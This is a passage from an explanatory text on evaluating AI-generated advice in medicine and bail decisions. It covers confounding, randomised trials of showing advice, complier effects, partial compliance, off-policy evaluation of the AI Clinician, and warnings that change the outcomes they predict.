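Both formulas work only if doctors followed the advice at least some of the time for every kind of patient. If they never prescribed the drug after a recent bleed, there are no cases to weight. If they prescribed it to one such patient in 100, that patient counts 100 times, and the whole estimate may depend on a single result. This problem is easy to spot because a few weights are enormous or the estimate changes sharply when the analyst drops one case. The analyst can then apply the formulas only to the kinds of patient for whom doctors' decisions varied, and use bounds for the rest.

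### Why hidden reasons defeat adjustment

Adjustment also requires that, among patients with the same record, those whose doctors followed the advice be no different from those whose doctors overrode it, which is much harder to check. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses weighting to get a single estimate under these two conditions. Without restrictions on how people chose which outcomes to reveal, it gets a range.

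Patients with the same record can differ a great deal if, for example, the record has no field for gait. Suppose the system again recommends the anticoagulant for another 100 patients with identical records. Half of them are unsteady on their feet, and their doctors can see this.

| Gait (not in the ledger) | Patients | Given the drug | Success rate with the drug | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
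| Steady | 50 | 40 | 90% | 70% |
| Unsteady | 50 | 10 | 50% | 70% |

Of the 50 patients on the drug, 41 did well (36 steady and 5 unsteady). Of the 50 without it, 35 did well. An analyst who adjusts for everything in the ledger will conclude that the 50 overrides were a mistake, and that the drug would have raised those patients' success rate from 70% to 82%. But 40 of those 50 patients were unsteady, and only 29 of the 50 (58%) would have done well on the drug. Following the advice would have lowered their success rate by 12 percentage points.

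Nothing in the data looks wrong, and every weight is a modest 2. The doubly robust estimate is also 82%, because neither of its models includes gait. Adding a million patients would make the analyst more confident without correcting the error. The error also grows with the doctors' skill, because the rejected advice looks better when doctors are better at picking out the patients whom the drug would harm.

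If the ledger had recorded gait, steady patients on the drug would have had a weight of 1.25 and unsteady ones a weight of 5. The estimate for all 100 patients would then have been the correct figure, 70%, which is worse than the 76% the doctors achieved.

An analyst can look for hidden reasons by running the same calculation on an outcome that the advice can't affect. For example, anticoagulants don't prevent falls, so if patients on the drug have fewer falls even after adjustment, they were probably steadier to begin with. A small randomised sample is a better check, because the analyst can see how far the adjusted estimate is from the randomised one.

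*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops a compromise between adjustment and worst-case bounds. The analyst states how far the missing outcomes could differ, on average, from the observed ones in similar cases, and reports the resulting range. Suppose the adjusted estimate is that the advice would have worked in 75% of the hospital's 200 disagreements, and hidden reasons could shift that figure by up to 10 points either way. The true rate is then between 65% and 85%, and the effect on the hospital is between −1 and +3 points. But the analyst has to choose the 10-point limit from knowledge of the setting, and can easily set it too low. In the gait example, it would have needed to be at least 24 points.

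### Randomising who sees the advice

A court or hospital that won't randomize its decisions may still randomize whether the decision-maker sees the advice, since a person then decides every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues work out what can be learned from this design. In their trial in Dane County, a judge either released each arrested person on a signature alone or required cash bail. The trial randomized whether the judge saw a risk score's recommendation before deciding.

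The paper judges each decision by what the person would have done if released. A false negative is a release followed by a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime if released. If a false negative costs 1 and a false positive costs c, the cost of a way of deciding is

share of false negatives + c × share of false positives

The steps are easiest to follow with counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published from the trial:

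| | Released, no new crime | Released, new crime | Cash bail | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 494 | 211 | 238 | 943 |
| Judge with the score | 503 | 202 | 243 | 948 |

False negatives made up 22.4% of the recorded cases without the score and 21.3% of those with it. The record has no count of false positives, because nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done if the judge had released them.

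Randomisation avoids this problem. It makes the two groups of arrestees alike, so about the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble if released. Judges released some of these people, and their outcomes are on record. The rest were detained and are the false positives. Because the two shares add up to the same total in both groups, a rise in one means an equal fall in the other. People who were released and committed no new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the score and 53.1% with it. Showing the score therefore reduced false positives by about 0.7 percentage points, even though the number of false positives in each group is unknown.

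If both kinds of error count equally, the judge made about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases with the score. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so this is no evidence of a real improvement. These figures come from the raw counts. The paper's own estimates are doubly robust and adjust for the characteristics of each case, and they also show no significant improvement. The probability in the formula is known to be one half because the researchers set it, so a poor outcome model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

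AI-alone is harder, because in no group did anyone simply carry out the score's recommendations. The researchers do know what the score recommended in every case, including those in which the judge didn't see it:

| Judge without the score | Score recommends release | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 510 | 195 |
| Required cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The 659 cases in which the judge and the score agree cancel out, as in the hospital's ledger. In the 195 cases where only the score recommended bail, the judge released the person, so the record shows whether the judge or the score was right. The remaining 89 people would have been released under the score, but the judge did not release them. If one of them would have stayed out of trouble, the score avoids a false positive and its loss falls by c. Otherwise it makes a false negative and its loss rises by 1. Each of these cases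 therefore widens the bounds by (1 + c) divided by the total number of cases.

If the two errors cost the same, the 89 cases give a width of about 19 points. The other group narrows it. After seeing the score, the judge went against a recommendation to release in only 70 of 948 cases, and because the groups are alike, outcomes from one can help fill the gaps in the other. That alone cuts the width to about 15 points. The paper's formula for the width is

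(1 + c) × (R − N − G)

R is the share of people whom the score would release. N is the share whom both the score and the judge would release and who then commit a new crime, and G is the share whom both would release and who don't. For each kind of case, the analyst takes the larger of the groups' figures for N, does the same for G, and then averages each over all cases. The bounds are narrow when the judge tends to follow the score's recommendations to release.

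Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues compare the design with leniency studies in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and note that the design does not need monotonicity. It does require that the score affect arrestees only through the judge's decision, and that seeing the score in one case not affect the judge's decisions in later ones. The researchers used only first arrests to make the second condition more plausible. If the judge gradually learned how the score worked and applied it from memory, the two groups would become more alike and any effect of the score would seem smaller. One warning sign would be that, as the trial went on, the judge's decisions in cases without the score came closer to what the score would have recommended.

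### What the bail trial found

The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, is a points formula based on age and criminal history. When its recommendation differed from the judge's decision, the recommendation was usually harsher, whether or not the judge had seen the score.

The counts above help explain how bounds alone could show that following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Suppose all 89 people whom the judge held to cash bail against the score's recommendation would have committed no new crime if released. The score would still have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge if more than 89 of the other 195 committed no new crime after release. The difference in false negatives was generally too small or uncertain to tell whether the score or the judge would have produced more.

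The judge's decisions did better overall than the score if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. At lower ratios, the data don't settle which did better, so the trial gives no answer for someone who thinks a new crime is much worse than an unnecessary demand for bail. The score did not do better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. For white arrestees and for women, the result was unclear at every ratio.

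The interim data cover about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) had already summarised the full trial, which found a change in decisions but no clear change in outcomes. Among people with the second-highest risk score for new crime, for instance, showing officials the score cut releases without cash bail from 58% to 45%. But 28% of all arrestees committed a new crime when officials had the score and 27% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

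The full trial also shows a weakness in scoring only the outcome under release. By that standard, requiring cash bail is correct whenever the person would have committed a crime if released, even if bail does nothing to prevent it. Griffin and colleagues' best guess is that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. If that is right, most of the "correct" bail decisions prevented no crime, and a ledger that compared actual crime rates would show little difference between the judge and any adviser, however well either predicted crime.

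The researchers also tested a language model that had played no part in the trial, since the method needs only a recommendation for each case, which anyone can generate later. Llama 3 was given the same facts about each arrestee as the score. It was also harsher than the judge, and would have required unnecessary bail more often in every group they examined. Llama 3 was superseded long ago, so this result is weak evidence about current models. Llama 3 was also at a disadvantage, because the judge might have had a police affidavit and heard from a defence lawyer. The data are public, so anyone can repeat the test with a newer model.

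### Following advice only where its worst case is better

Ben-Michael and colleagues also propose a cautious rule for deciding when to follow an AI's advice. For each type of case x, let U(x) be the upper bound on the loss from the AI's errors minus the loss from the human's. In its simplest form, the rule is to follow the advice only where U(x) is below zero, which means the AI would do better than the human even if every unknown outcome were the one least favorable to the AI. The human decides all other cases.

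In Dane County, the researchers looked for the best rule of this kind based on the three risk scores, requiring it to move in only one direction as the scores rose. The rule they found followed the recommendation only for people with a warning flag for violent crime and relatively high scores for both missing court and new crime. The guaranteed reduction in the error rate was only about 0.4 percentage points.

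In the invented hospital, the rule would never favour the advice without a trial, however many cases the ledger held. If nobody has carried out the advice, in the worst case it would have failed every time, and that can't beat the doctors' results. In the bail study, though, releasing someone reveals the outcome that the paper scores. If the judge releases a group of people for whom the score recommended bail, and most of them commit new crimes, the record alone shows that the score was right about them. The hospital would have to run its trial first and then apply the rule to the lower end of the interval, which is −1, so the doctors would keep the decision.

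This caution favours whoever is already in charge. The hospital's best estimate is that the advice would improve its results by 2 points, but under the rule it still rejects the advice. If the AI had been making the decisions all along, the same reasoning would leave it in charge until someone showed that the doctors did better.

### Carrying a trial over to an updated model

By the time a trial ends, the vendor may have replaced the model. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how to use the old trial to bound what would happen if people worked with the new version. The result depends on how people respond to the advice as well as on the advice itself.

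When a new version of a model gives a patient the same output as the old one, the old results should carry over, except that doctors may trust the new version more or less than the old one. Chen and Oberst assume that a given output never leads to a worse result when it comes from a better-performing model. They also assume that some outputs, such as an alarm staying silent, leave doctors acting as they would without the alarm, so results from the group without AI can be used too.

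The method is less precise for outputs that no similar patient received in the trial. If a hospital lowers the threshold of its sepsis alarm, for example, the alarm will sound for patients whom the old version never flagged, and the old trial doesn't show how doctors would respond. The method has to allow for every possible result in those cases, so the bounds get wide. Chen and Oberst therefore suggest including several models in the original trial, which also makes it possible to test their assumptions.

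*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) narrows these bounds by taking into account whether each prediction was correct. It makes two monotonicity assumptions, which differ from the one in leniency studies. The first is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one would have for the same person. The second is that a prediction from a model that performs better on a given kind of patient does at least as much good if correct, and at least as much harm if wrong, as the same prediction from a worse model, because people are more likely to believe the better model.

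Suppose a hospital tested an old X-ray model on 1,000 patients, and a new version gives the same answer for 900 of them. Doctors trust both versions equally, so nothing changes for those 900. The new version is right about 70 patients whom the old one got wrong, and 42 of those did well in the trial. It is wrong about 30 whom the old one got right, and 24 of those did well. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of these 100 patients could do well with the new version, compared with 66 in the trial, so the hospital's success rate could change by between −6.6 and +3.4 percentage points. Under the first assumption, at least 42 of the 70 and at most 24 of the 30 would do well, which narrows the range to between −2.4 and +2.8 points.

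Zhang and colleagues tested their method in simulations. They used the characteristics of real arrestees from Dane County, but simulated how judges responded to alerts and what happened next. Outcomes ran from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Simulated situation | Width of bounds, Chen and Oberst | Width of bounds, Zhang and colleagues | Bounds, Zhang and colleagues | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial, lower alert threshold | 0.704 | 0.331 | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.726 |
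| Earlier trial, new risk score | 0.362 | 0.121 | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.728 |
| No trial, few alerts | 0.281 | 0.140 | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.696 |
| No trial, many alerts | 0.802 | 0.454 | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.695 |
| No trial, few alerts, some correct answers missing | 0.281 | 0.204 | 0.586 to 0.790 | 0.697 |

The new bounds were narrower every time and always contained the true value. In the first situation, the old version had raised alerts for 28.1% of people and the new version for 80.2%, which is why even the narrower bounds are wide. The situations without a trial used only records from before any AI was in use, so an organisation could try the method before its first trial. But the researchers programmed the simulated judges to respond more strongly to more precise alerts. This largely built in the trust assumption, so the results can't show whether real judges behave that way.

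A trial of two or more models can disprove either assumption. The first is false if, when one model was right and another wrong, people did better on average with the wrong prediction. The second is false if, when both models gave the same correct answer, outcomes were worse with the model that performs better on such cases. A similar check works for shared wrong answers. Passing these tests proves little, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The assumptions concern every individual, but the tests compare only averages, so benefits to some people can hide harm to others. A future model could also violate an assumption that held for all the models in the trial.

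The first assumption is especially open to doubt. A scan can correctly find a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused trouble, and the treatment can then do harm. The assumption even fails for some people in the paper's simulation, which subtracts a small penalty whenever a judge requires bail. Someone who would miss court with or without bail ends up slightly worse off if a correct alert leads the judge to require it. The bounds still held, perhaps because the penalty was small. In the real Dane County, where bail apparently changed the behaviour of only about one arrestee in 20, most correct alerts that led to bail would have done some harm and no good.

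The trust assumption requires people to know roughly how well the model performs on each kind of case. They need time to learn this about a new version, and a single memorable mistake could make doctors distrust a model that is better on average. The bounds can also change with how the analyst measures performance. For example, an update that catches more cases of sepsis but raises more false alarms is better by one measure and worse by another.

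Finally, the method works best when the correct answer is known for everyone in the trial and doesn't depend on the prediction. It suits X-rays and tumour mutations, where later tests can settle the diagnosis, but not bail, because the court never learns what people given cash bail would have done if released. The main simulations assumed that these outcomes were known. For the man with atrial fibrillation, no later test could show whether "start an anticoagulant" was the correct advice, so a hospital that updates such a system would probably need a new trial.

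## When users follow only part of the advice

Many decisions fall between following the advice and refusing it, the only two cases considered so far. Suppose the system recommends starting an anticoagulant and stopping aspirin. Doctors may follow this advice for some patients and not others. With a single patient, a doctor may start the anticoagulant but keep the aspirin, prescribe half the recommended dose, or follow the advice in full for three months and then abandon it.

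Different kinds of partial compliance need different calculations, and a ledger that records only whether the doctor followed the advice can't support most of them. The ledger should record what the doctor ordered, at what dose, and when each order started and stopped.

### Following the advice in some cases

In a hypothetical trial, the system recommends a drug for each of 2,000 patients. The hospital shows the advice to the doctor in a randomly chosen half of the cases and hides it in the other half.

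| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Given the drug | 300 | 600 |
| Did well with the drug | 180 (60%) | 420 (70%) |
| Did well without the drug | 530 of 700 (76%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Did well in total | 710 (71%) | 740 (74%) |

An ordinary ledger would contain only the last column, where 70% of patients did well when doctors followed the advice and 80% did well when doctors refused it. The doctors chose whom to treat, perhaps mostly sicker patients, so the difference that makes the drug seem harmful reflects both the drug's effect and the doctors' reasons for prescribing it.

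Comparing the whole columns avoids this, because chance decided which patients went into each. Showing doctors the advice raised the share of patients who did well by 3 percentage points. This is the effect of offering the advice, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. It is small partly because the advice changed only some decisions. To find out what the drug did in those cases, we have to sort patients by what their doctors would do with and without seeing the advice.

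| Type | Advice hidden | Advice shown | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | Drug | Drug | 30% |
| Complier | No drug | Drug | 30% |
| Never-taker | No drug | No drug | 40% |
| Defier | Drug | No drug | 0% (assumed) |

The type belongs to a patient and a doctor together, since another doctor might have decided differently. If there are no defiers, the trial reveals the size of each group. The 300 patients who got the drug while the advice was hidden are always-takers. The 400 who went without it although the doctor saw the advice are never-takers. The remaining 30% are compliers, and because only their treatment changed, they must account for the whole 3-point gain:

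effect among compliers = (change in success rate) ÷ (change in treatment rate) = 3 ÷ 30 = 10 points

This is the same division as in the comparison of lenient and strict doctors. The counts show why the simple comparison wrongly favored going without the drug. Always-takers did well 60% of the time, which lowered the average for treated patients. Removing them from the 600 treated patients leaves 300 compliers, of whom 240 (80%) did well. A similar subtraction in the other column shows that 70% of compliers did well without the drug.

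AI-alone would also give the drug to the 40% of patients who are never-takers, and the trial has no data on how they would do on it. Without it, they do well 80% of the time, so treating them could change the hospital's overall success rate by anything from −32 to +8 points. If the drug helped them as much as it helped the compliers, the gain would be 4 points. But their doctors saw the advice and still withheld the drug, perhaps because they expected it to do harm.

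With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% interval for the 3-point gain is about −1 to +7 points. Dividing by 0.30 widens it to about −3 to +23 points for the compliers. A real hospital would need about 3,500 patients in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a 3-point gain.

### What the complier calculation assumes

Two of the four assumptions are that the hospital decides at random when to show the advice, and that seeing it in one case does not change a doctor's decisions in other cases. The other two are easier to overlook.

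One assumption is monotonicity, from leniency studies, which here means that there are no defiers. Suppose some doctors distrust the software so much that they withhold a drug they would otherwise have prescribed. The trial's overall rates would be the same if 40% of patients were compliers, who gain 5 points from the drug, and 10% were defiers, who lose 10 points from it. The advice would still raise treatment by 30 points and good outcomes by 3 points, and the formula would still give an effect of 10 points, which is wrong for both groups.

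The calculation also assumes that advice affects patients only by changing whether they get the drug, which economists call the exclusion assumption. If the advice also prompted doctors to book an extra check-up, and the check-ups produced 2 of the 3 points, the drug would account for only 1 point, and its effect among compliers would be 3.3 points instead of 10. The effect of offering the advice would still be 3 points, so someone deciding only whether to keep the software on doesn't need either assumption.

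### Following some parts, or half the dose

Advice on sepsis, in which a severe infection causes organs to fail, usually has at least two parts. A doctor has to decide how much fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested how 228 US critical care physicians used such advice on difficult written cases. Five sepsis experts had graded every possible treatment in advance. (This is process grading, which scores a decision by expert opinion instead of by what happens to the patient.)

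Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time. Another 33.2% of the time, they chose one at most a step away from it on a grid of fluid and vasopressor levels. Their choices were optimal in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the recommendation would have been optimal in 31.8%. When the advice was poor, physicians who stayed within a step of it were far more likely to find an optimal treatment than those who went further.

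Unaided physicians chose optimal treatments 47.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the advice helped. But a ledger that required an exact match would have recorded nearly three quarters of these decisions as overrides, although many were close to the recommendation. It would also have violated the exclusion assumption. If advice leads a doctor to a better plan that the ledger counts as a refusal, the outcome improves while the recorded decision stays the same. A few physicians described something like this, including one who wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

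To score advice in parts, the ledger needs a separate decision and reason for each part. An analyst can then compare similar patients whose doctors differed on one part and did the same thing on the others. If the parts work independently, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. But suppose the system recommends starting an anticoagulant and stopping aspirin, with these invented results:

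| Anticoagulant | Aspirin | Patients who do well |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | Continued | 75% |
| Started | Continued | 70% |
| Not started | Stopped | 72% |
| Started | Stopped | 85% |

Starting the anticoagulant without stopping the aspirin lowers the success rate by 5 points, because the two drugs together cause more bleeding. Stopping the aspirin without starting the anticoagulant lowers it by 3 points. Adding these effects predicts that 67% of patients would do well on the full advice, but the true figure is 85%. If no doctor followed both parts, the ledger would make good advice look harmful. Advice with five yes-or-no parts has 32 possible combinations, most of them too rare to compare, so it is better to decide in advance which parts belong together and score those as one piece of advice.

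A half dose is a separate treatment with its own potential outcome. It may give much less than half the protection and still cause bleeding, so a stroke on half the dose is weak evidence against the full dose. Half doses can also distort the complier calculation if seeing the advice leads some doctors to prescribe a half dose instead of nothing, and the ledger counts these patients as untreated. The numerator then includes any benefit to these patients, but the denominator leaves them out, so the drug looks more effective than it is.

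### Following the advice for some of the time

Doctors usually review a drug like an anticoagulant repeatedly. Suppose the system gives new advice at each of ten reviews, and doctors follow it 80% of the time, independently at each review. They would then follow all of the advice for only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of patients. With twenty reviews, the figure is about 1%. Real agreement tends to cluster in certain patients and doctors, so doctors may follow all of the advice for more patients than this, but long histories of full agreement will still be scarce.

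Off-policy evaluation can use the surviving histories to stand in for the rest. Let A and D at step t be the advice and the decision at that step, and let p at step t be the probability, given everything on record by then, that the decision matches the advice. Each history gets an importance weight:

w = product over all steps of [1{Dₜ = Aₜ} ÷ pₜ]

A patient's weight, w, is zero if doctors departed from the advice even once. If they followed it at all ten steps, with a probability of 0.8 each time, w is 1/0.8¹⁰, or about 9.3. The average of w × Y over all patients, where Y is the outcome, estimates how patients would have done on average if doctors had always followed the advice. With one step, this is the inverse-probability weighting used for single decisions.

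Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, a method called weighted importance sampling. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes but introduces some bias, and it can't compensate for a lack of histories in which the advice was followed.

Another method, which epidemiologists call cloning, censoring and weighting, also uses the time before a patient's treatment departs from the advice. Suppose a hospital wants to compare starting a drug within three months with not starting it in that time. The analyst makes two copies of every patient's record, one for each strategy. If the doctor starts the drug in month two, the "don't start" copy no longer fits its strategy, so the analyst censors it, ignoring everything in that copy after that point. The other copy continues. The analyst then gives extra weight to the remaining copies so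 that they also represent similar copies that were censored.

The copying matters because some patients die early. Someone who dies in month one without the drug might have been about to start it. If the analyst sorted patients by whether they ever got the drug, all such deaths would fall in the no-drug group, while everyone in the drug group would have lived long enough to receive it. A useless drug would then appear to save lives. With copies, an early death counts equally under both strategies.

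The reweighting step corrects for the reasons doctors change course. Suppose the system advises 100 patients to stay on a drug, and 20 of them have a minor bleed by the next review.

| At the review | Patients | Stay on the drug | Of those, do well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed | 80 | 60 | 54 | 1.33 |
| Minor bleed | 20 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Of the 65 patients who stay on the drug, 56 (86%) do well. But doctors took most of the patients with bleeds off it, so this group is healthier than the original 100. With the weights, the estimate is 54 × 1.33 + 2 × 4, or 80 good results in 100. Adjusting for the bleed in an ordinary regression could cause a different error. The drug may have caused the bleed, and the adjustment would then remove some of the drug's harm from the estimate.

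Like adjustment for single decisions, both methods fail if doctors act on something the ledger leaves out, and here the ledger has to record doctors' important reasons at every step.

### Advice for a situation the AI would not have created

A ledger of repeated decisions contains new advice at each step, but the later entries depend on what the doctor did earlier, so they can't simply be scored separately and added up. When the man with atrial fibrillation returned after his stroke, the system would have advised on a patient who had gone seven months without an anticoagulant. If the doctor had prescribed the drug at the start, the patient's history would have been different, and the system might have given different advice. Trading records have the same problem when the system recommends selling shares that it would never have bought.

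The earlier rule that agreements cancel therefore applies only to whole histories. If the doctor and the system disagree in month one and agree for the next nine months, those nine agreements don't cancel, because the first decision may have changed every result that followed. Advice logged after month one can still help answer the narrower question of how patients would do if doctors treated them as usual up to a certain point and followed the AI from then on.

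### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to score repeated medical advice from old records is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It used reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of actions with the best long-term result. The team divided patients into 750 states of health, and the system chose from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. They trained it on data from one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other intensive care units.

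Weighted importance sampling gave a median value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI's, on a scale from −100 (death) to +100 (survival). The paper also plotted mortality against the gap between the dose patients received and the dose the AI recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero and rose in both directions, which made it look as though patients died because their doctors had strayed from the advice.

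The plot can have this shape even when the advice is worthless. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had drawn it some months earlier for a similar system and then for two absurd ones. One picked doses at random, and the other never treated anybody. All three plots had much the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. (Three members of the AI Clinician team were coauthors of this warning.)

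Patients who received no drug match the no-treatment system's advice exactly, and those who received the most are furthest from it. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die, so mortality rises with distance from the system's advice. Random advice produces nearly the same plot because most of the dose levels were tiny compared with the highest one, so a random recommendation was close to zero on the plot's scale unless it was the top level.

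The weighted estimates relied on very few patients. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, an average of only 25 had treatment that matched the learned advice throughout. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a system that always recommended the doctors' most common choice would have matched the treatment of only 167 patients. Never treating anyone seemed to be the best policy by one of the weighted estimates, because the only patients left in that calculation were those well enough to need no treatment.

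Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied to another group of critics that this bias towards healthy patients could not explain their result, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also said they had limited it to treatments that doctors used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommendation, but in the other 237, at most 5% did. In those 237 states, one matching decision has to be weighted about 20 times or more, and two in a row about 400 times or more. The reply shows that the AI Clinician was not a "do nothing" policy, but it doesn't remove the doubt about the estimate. The team also stressed that the system was far from ready for use on patients.

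After the warning, *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the plot again, taking lower mortality near the recommended dose as a sign that following the AI could improve survival. The records may also contain too little information to show the effects of treatment. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, found that knowing which treatment doctors gave did not significantly improve predictions of how sepsis would progress. They suggest that doctors may treat similar patients too similarly for the effects to show.

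A later study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), replaced the 25 choices with a single decision, whether to start vasopressin in a given hour. Doctors can add this drug when the usual vasopressor isn't enough. The researchers tested their rule on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals whose data hadn't been used to train it, using weights that accounted for how each patient's condition changed over time. When treatment agreed with the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (95% interval 9% to 27%).

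The team also looked for hidden bias by checking outcomes that the rule shouldn't affect, such as whether patients died in odd or even hours. They found no significant link, but the odds ratio was 1.17 with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, so the check could have missed a fairly large bias. The main result was also fragile, losing statistical significance when the team used two-hour instead of one-hour steps. When both the rule and the doctor started vasopressin, only 14% of patients got it in the hour the rule recommended. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, urges caution because pooled trials of vasopressin-type drugs had found only a 5% lower risk of death, which could be due to chance.

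Other evidence on timing is mixed. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes a study in which starting vasopressin within six hours was associated with 31% lower odds of death. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses a different study from the same year and concludes that the severity of the shock matters more than any cutoff in hours.

A randomised trial should be more informative. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes a trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at either a low or a high dose of the other drugs. Doctors may depart from the assigned strategy when they think a patient needs something else. Comparing patients by their hospital's assigned strategy gives the effect of offering that strategy, even if many doctors don't follow it. But the trial tests two simple thresholds,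 so it won't show whether the learned rule is better than doctors' judgment.

### Changing the advice to allow for partial compliance

The best plan for a machine that acts alone may be bad advice for doctors who will follow only part of it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) proves this with a small example. A doctor uses a standard treatment that works well. A new treatment is slightly better, but only if the doctor also follows the system's advice at the next step. The doctor's usual choice at that step would leave the patient permanently worse off.

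Suppose each period in good health is worth 1 and each period in the bad state −1, with every period counting 1% less than the one before. By Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's formula, the standard treatment is then worth 98.0, and the new plan is worth 98.1 if the doctor follows it completely. If the doctor follows each recommendation with a probability of 95%, the new plan is worth 88.8, more than 9 below the standard treatment, because it brings patients to a point where the doctor's old habits are dangerous. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the loss can be arbitrarily large for any level of compliance below 100%.

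That is a worst case, and their other results are less alarming. In a simulated machine-repair problem, ignoring partial compliance lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return, but the best advice stayed the same when compliance was at least 88%. When decisions are separate, so that one patient's treatment doesn't affect what happens next, random lapses in compliance reduce the benefit of the advice without changing which advice is best. For linked decisions, the remedy is to estimate how often people will comply and choose the plan that does best at that rate. If the estimate and the model are right, the result is never worse than current practice.

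However, this model assumes that departures from the advice are unrelated to any information the doctor has and the system lacks. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) allows for such private information. It defines three potential decisions for each case: what the person would do if advised to act, if advised not to act, and if given no advice. Compliers follow whichever advice they get, while always-takers and never-takers make the same decision regardless. If advice never leads anyone to do the opposite, it can change outcomes only among compliers. The designer should therefore recommend what is best for compliers, even if something else would be better on average for everyone.

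An online hiring game with 1,083 participants tested the idea. Participants knew which job each invented applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good hires, so participants needed no help with them. Participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time without advice, and 76.2% of the time with advice from the algorithm that would have been most accurate on its own. With a version designed to give the best advice on the other applicants, ignoring the engineers, they were right 81.6% of the time. They went against this version more often, 25.6% of the time compared with 19.7%, so a low compliance rate can mean that people are using advice well. However, the game was much simpler than a hospital, and its designers knew exactly where people would need help.

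If a system recommends the standard treatment because it expects the doctor to mishandle the new one, the ledger entry does not show what the AI would do by itself. Scoring that entry as AI-alone would underrate a system that could have carried out the better plan. A hospital whose system adapts its advice to the doctor should record both the recommendation the doctor saw and the plan the system would have chosen if it had expected full compliance.

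## When advice changes the outcome it predicts

Performativity is the effect of a prediction or piece of advice on the outcome it concerns. Suppose a system warns that a patient will probably die, the doctor acts on the warning, and the patient survives. The ledger then records a forecast of death and a patient who survived, and the entry looks the same whether the warning was a false alarm or saved the patient's life. The ledger makes other kinds of advice look better than they were.

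### Warnings that prevent the harm

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. A model read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and identified those at high risk of death. In one group, the system warned their doctors. In the other, the model still ran, but doctors saw its output only after the trial.

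The model flagged almost the same share of patients in both groups, 8.9% and 8.6%. According to *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, 16% of the flagged patients died when doctors got the warning and 23% when they didn't. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, puts the reduction in risk at about 31% (95% interval 10% to 47%).

A ledger that held only the patients whose doctors got warnings would show 84 survivors for every 100 flagged patients, and someone counting false alarms would include all 84. Without the warnings, the count would have been 77. The warnings apparently saved the other seven patients, but the tally includes them as errors by the system.

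The error makes a useful warning look inaccurate, and it grows as people get better at responding. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast of a disease's spread that leads to drastic public health measures and then seems to have been wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that defeat themselves. A hospital might therefore turn off a working alarm because its accuracy had dropped.

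### Forecasts that bring themselves about

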